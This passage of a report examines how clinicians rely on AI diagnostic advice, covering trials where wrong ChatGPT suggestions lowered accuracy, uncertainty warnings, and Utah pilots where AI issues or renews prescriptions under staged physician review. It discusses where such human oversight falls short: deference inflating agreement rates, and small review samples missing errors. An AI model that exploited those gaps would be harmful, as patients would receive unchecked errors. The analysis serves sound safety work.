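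Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% in the group with errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

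Only half of the cases in the second group contained errors. If the harm was confined to those cases, wrong advice lowered scores on them by about 28 points. This happened even though using ChatGPT was optional. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial was small and used written cases. It compared wrong advice with right advice, so it does not establish how the physicians would have done with no advice. Still, it suggests that a clinician who receives a referral together with the model's wrong diagnosis may accept that diagnosis. Showing the case before the model's answer might reduce that risk.

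Explanations may not be enough to prevent the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour's team in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Other clinicians tend to keep their own answer even when the AI is right. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were initially wrong in 1,384 decisions where the AI was right, and they followed its advice in only 139 (10%). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases and lost the right answer in the other 82. The result was a small net gain of 57 correct decisions.

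Ten of the 57 studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* described over-reliance or related biases, and others described clinicians dismissing alerts. Some studies also found that clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make a mistake, even when its overall performance was within the expected range. A referral system shows its reviewers the model's worst answers, so it could also make them lose trust in the model.

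### Whether a warning changes the decision

A warning would be useful if it made clinicians more sceptical of wrong answers than of right ones. Some evidence suggests that clinicians need such a warning. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, they were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident when the AI was on, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. The researchers plan to show the model's certainty beside its suggestion.

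*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of early cancer detection in the oesophagus, suggests that an uncertainty warning could appear in cases where AI misleads doctors. When wrong AI guidance led doctors to change a correct decision, the AI's assessment was unstable 45.8% of the time, and the doctors were less confident. The researchers did not test whether displaying the AI's uncertainty would have changed the doctors' decisions.

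One experiment on sore throats came closer to testing such a display. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports average trust ratings of 4.95 for a familiar clinical checklist and 4.65 for an AI tool that displayed its performance characteristics. The AI's recommendations were always correct, so the experiment could not measure whether the display helped doctors reject wrong ones. The review rates the certainty of evidence on referral and testing decisions as very low.

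High agreement could do harm if clinicians read it as proof. A trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study of general practice, described "a false sense of security" when the AI reached the same idea. A label showing that all ten runs agreed might strengthen that feeling, even when all ten were wrong. A service could avoid this by flagging only disagreement.

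Neither of the main tests of referral rules included this step. Wang and colleagues have not evaluated whether their records of disagreement are useful to clinicians, and Zhang and colleagues call for prospective studies of clinicians' reliance and workload.

### Review by schedule in Utah

Live prescribing pilots in Utah show another way to allocate clinicians' time. In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

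| Stage | What the physician reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Prescriptions the AI has issued | Daily, afterwards |
| Final stage | A sample of prescriptions | Weekly, afterwards |

The review schedule depends on how many patients the AI has treated, not on how uncertain it is about a particular patient. In the final stage, a physician reviews a prescription only if it falls in the sample. Nolla also limits the danger by restricting the AI to approved topical treatments and excluding severe acne.

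Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If the true agreement rate were 96%, physicians would disagree with about 20 prescriptions in a stage of 500, after patients had already received them. Price may be one reason to review fewer cases in advance. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month, which would not pay for much of a physician's time.

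In another pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out a schedule of three phases much like Nolla's. In every phase, the AI must also send a physician any case that falls outside guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician as well. Legion's AI must escalate on signs such as suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

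These triggers depend on the patient's characteristics, whereas a disagreement rule depends on how much the model's answers vary between runs. The two could work together, since a pregnancy trigger catches a case even if all ten runs agree, and disagreement may catch a difficult case that fits no trigger.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the later stages of such pilots, when human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

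The pilots move between phases partly based on how often physicians agree with the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly agreement rates, with separate rates for renewals the AI accepted and denied. But a physician who approves a prescription after seeing the AI's decision may be deferring to it, as the physicians in the NEJM AI trial seem to have done. The agreement rate would then be higher than the AI's true accuracy. It would be a fairer measure if some physicians decided before seeing the AI's answer.

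Unlike referral by disagreement, random review can find unanimous errors. It also measures the error rate among released cases, which a hospital needs to know whether its threshold still holds. But small samples often miss errors. If 1% of released prescriptions are wrong, a weekly sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and reaching a 95% chance takes a sample of 299.
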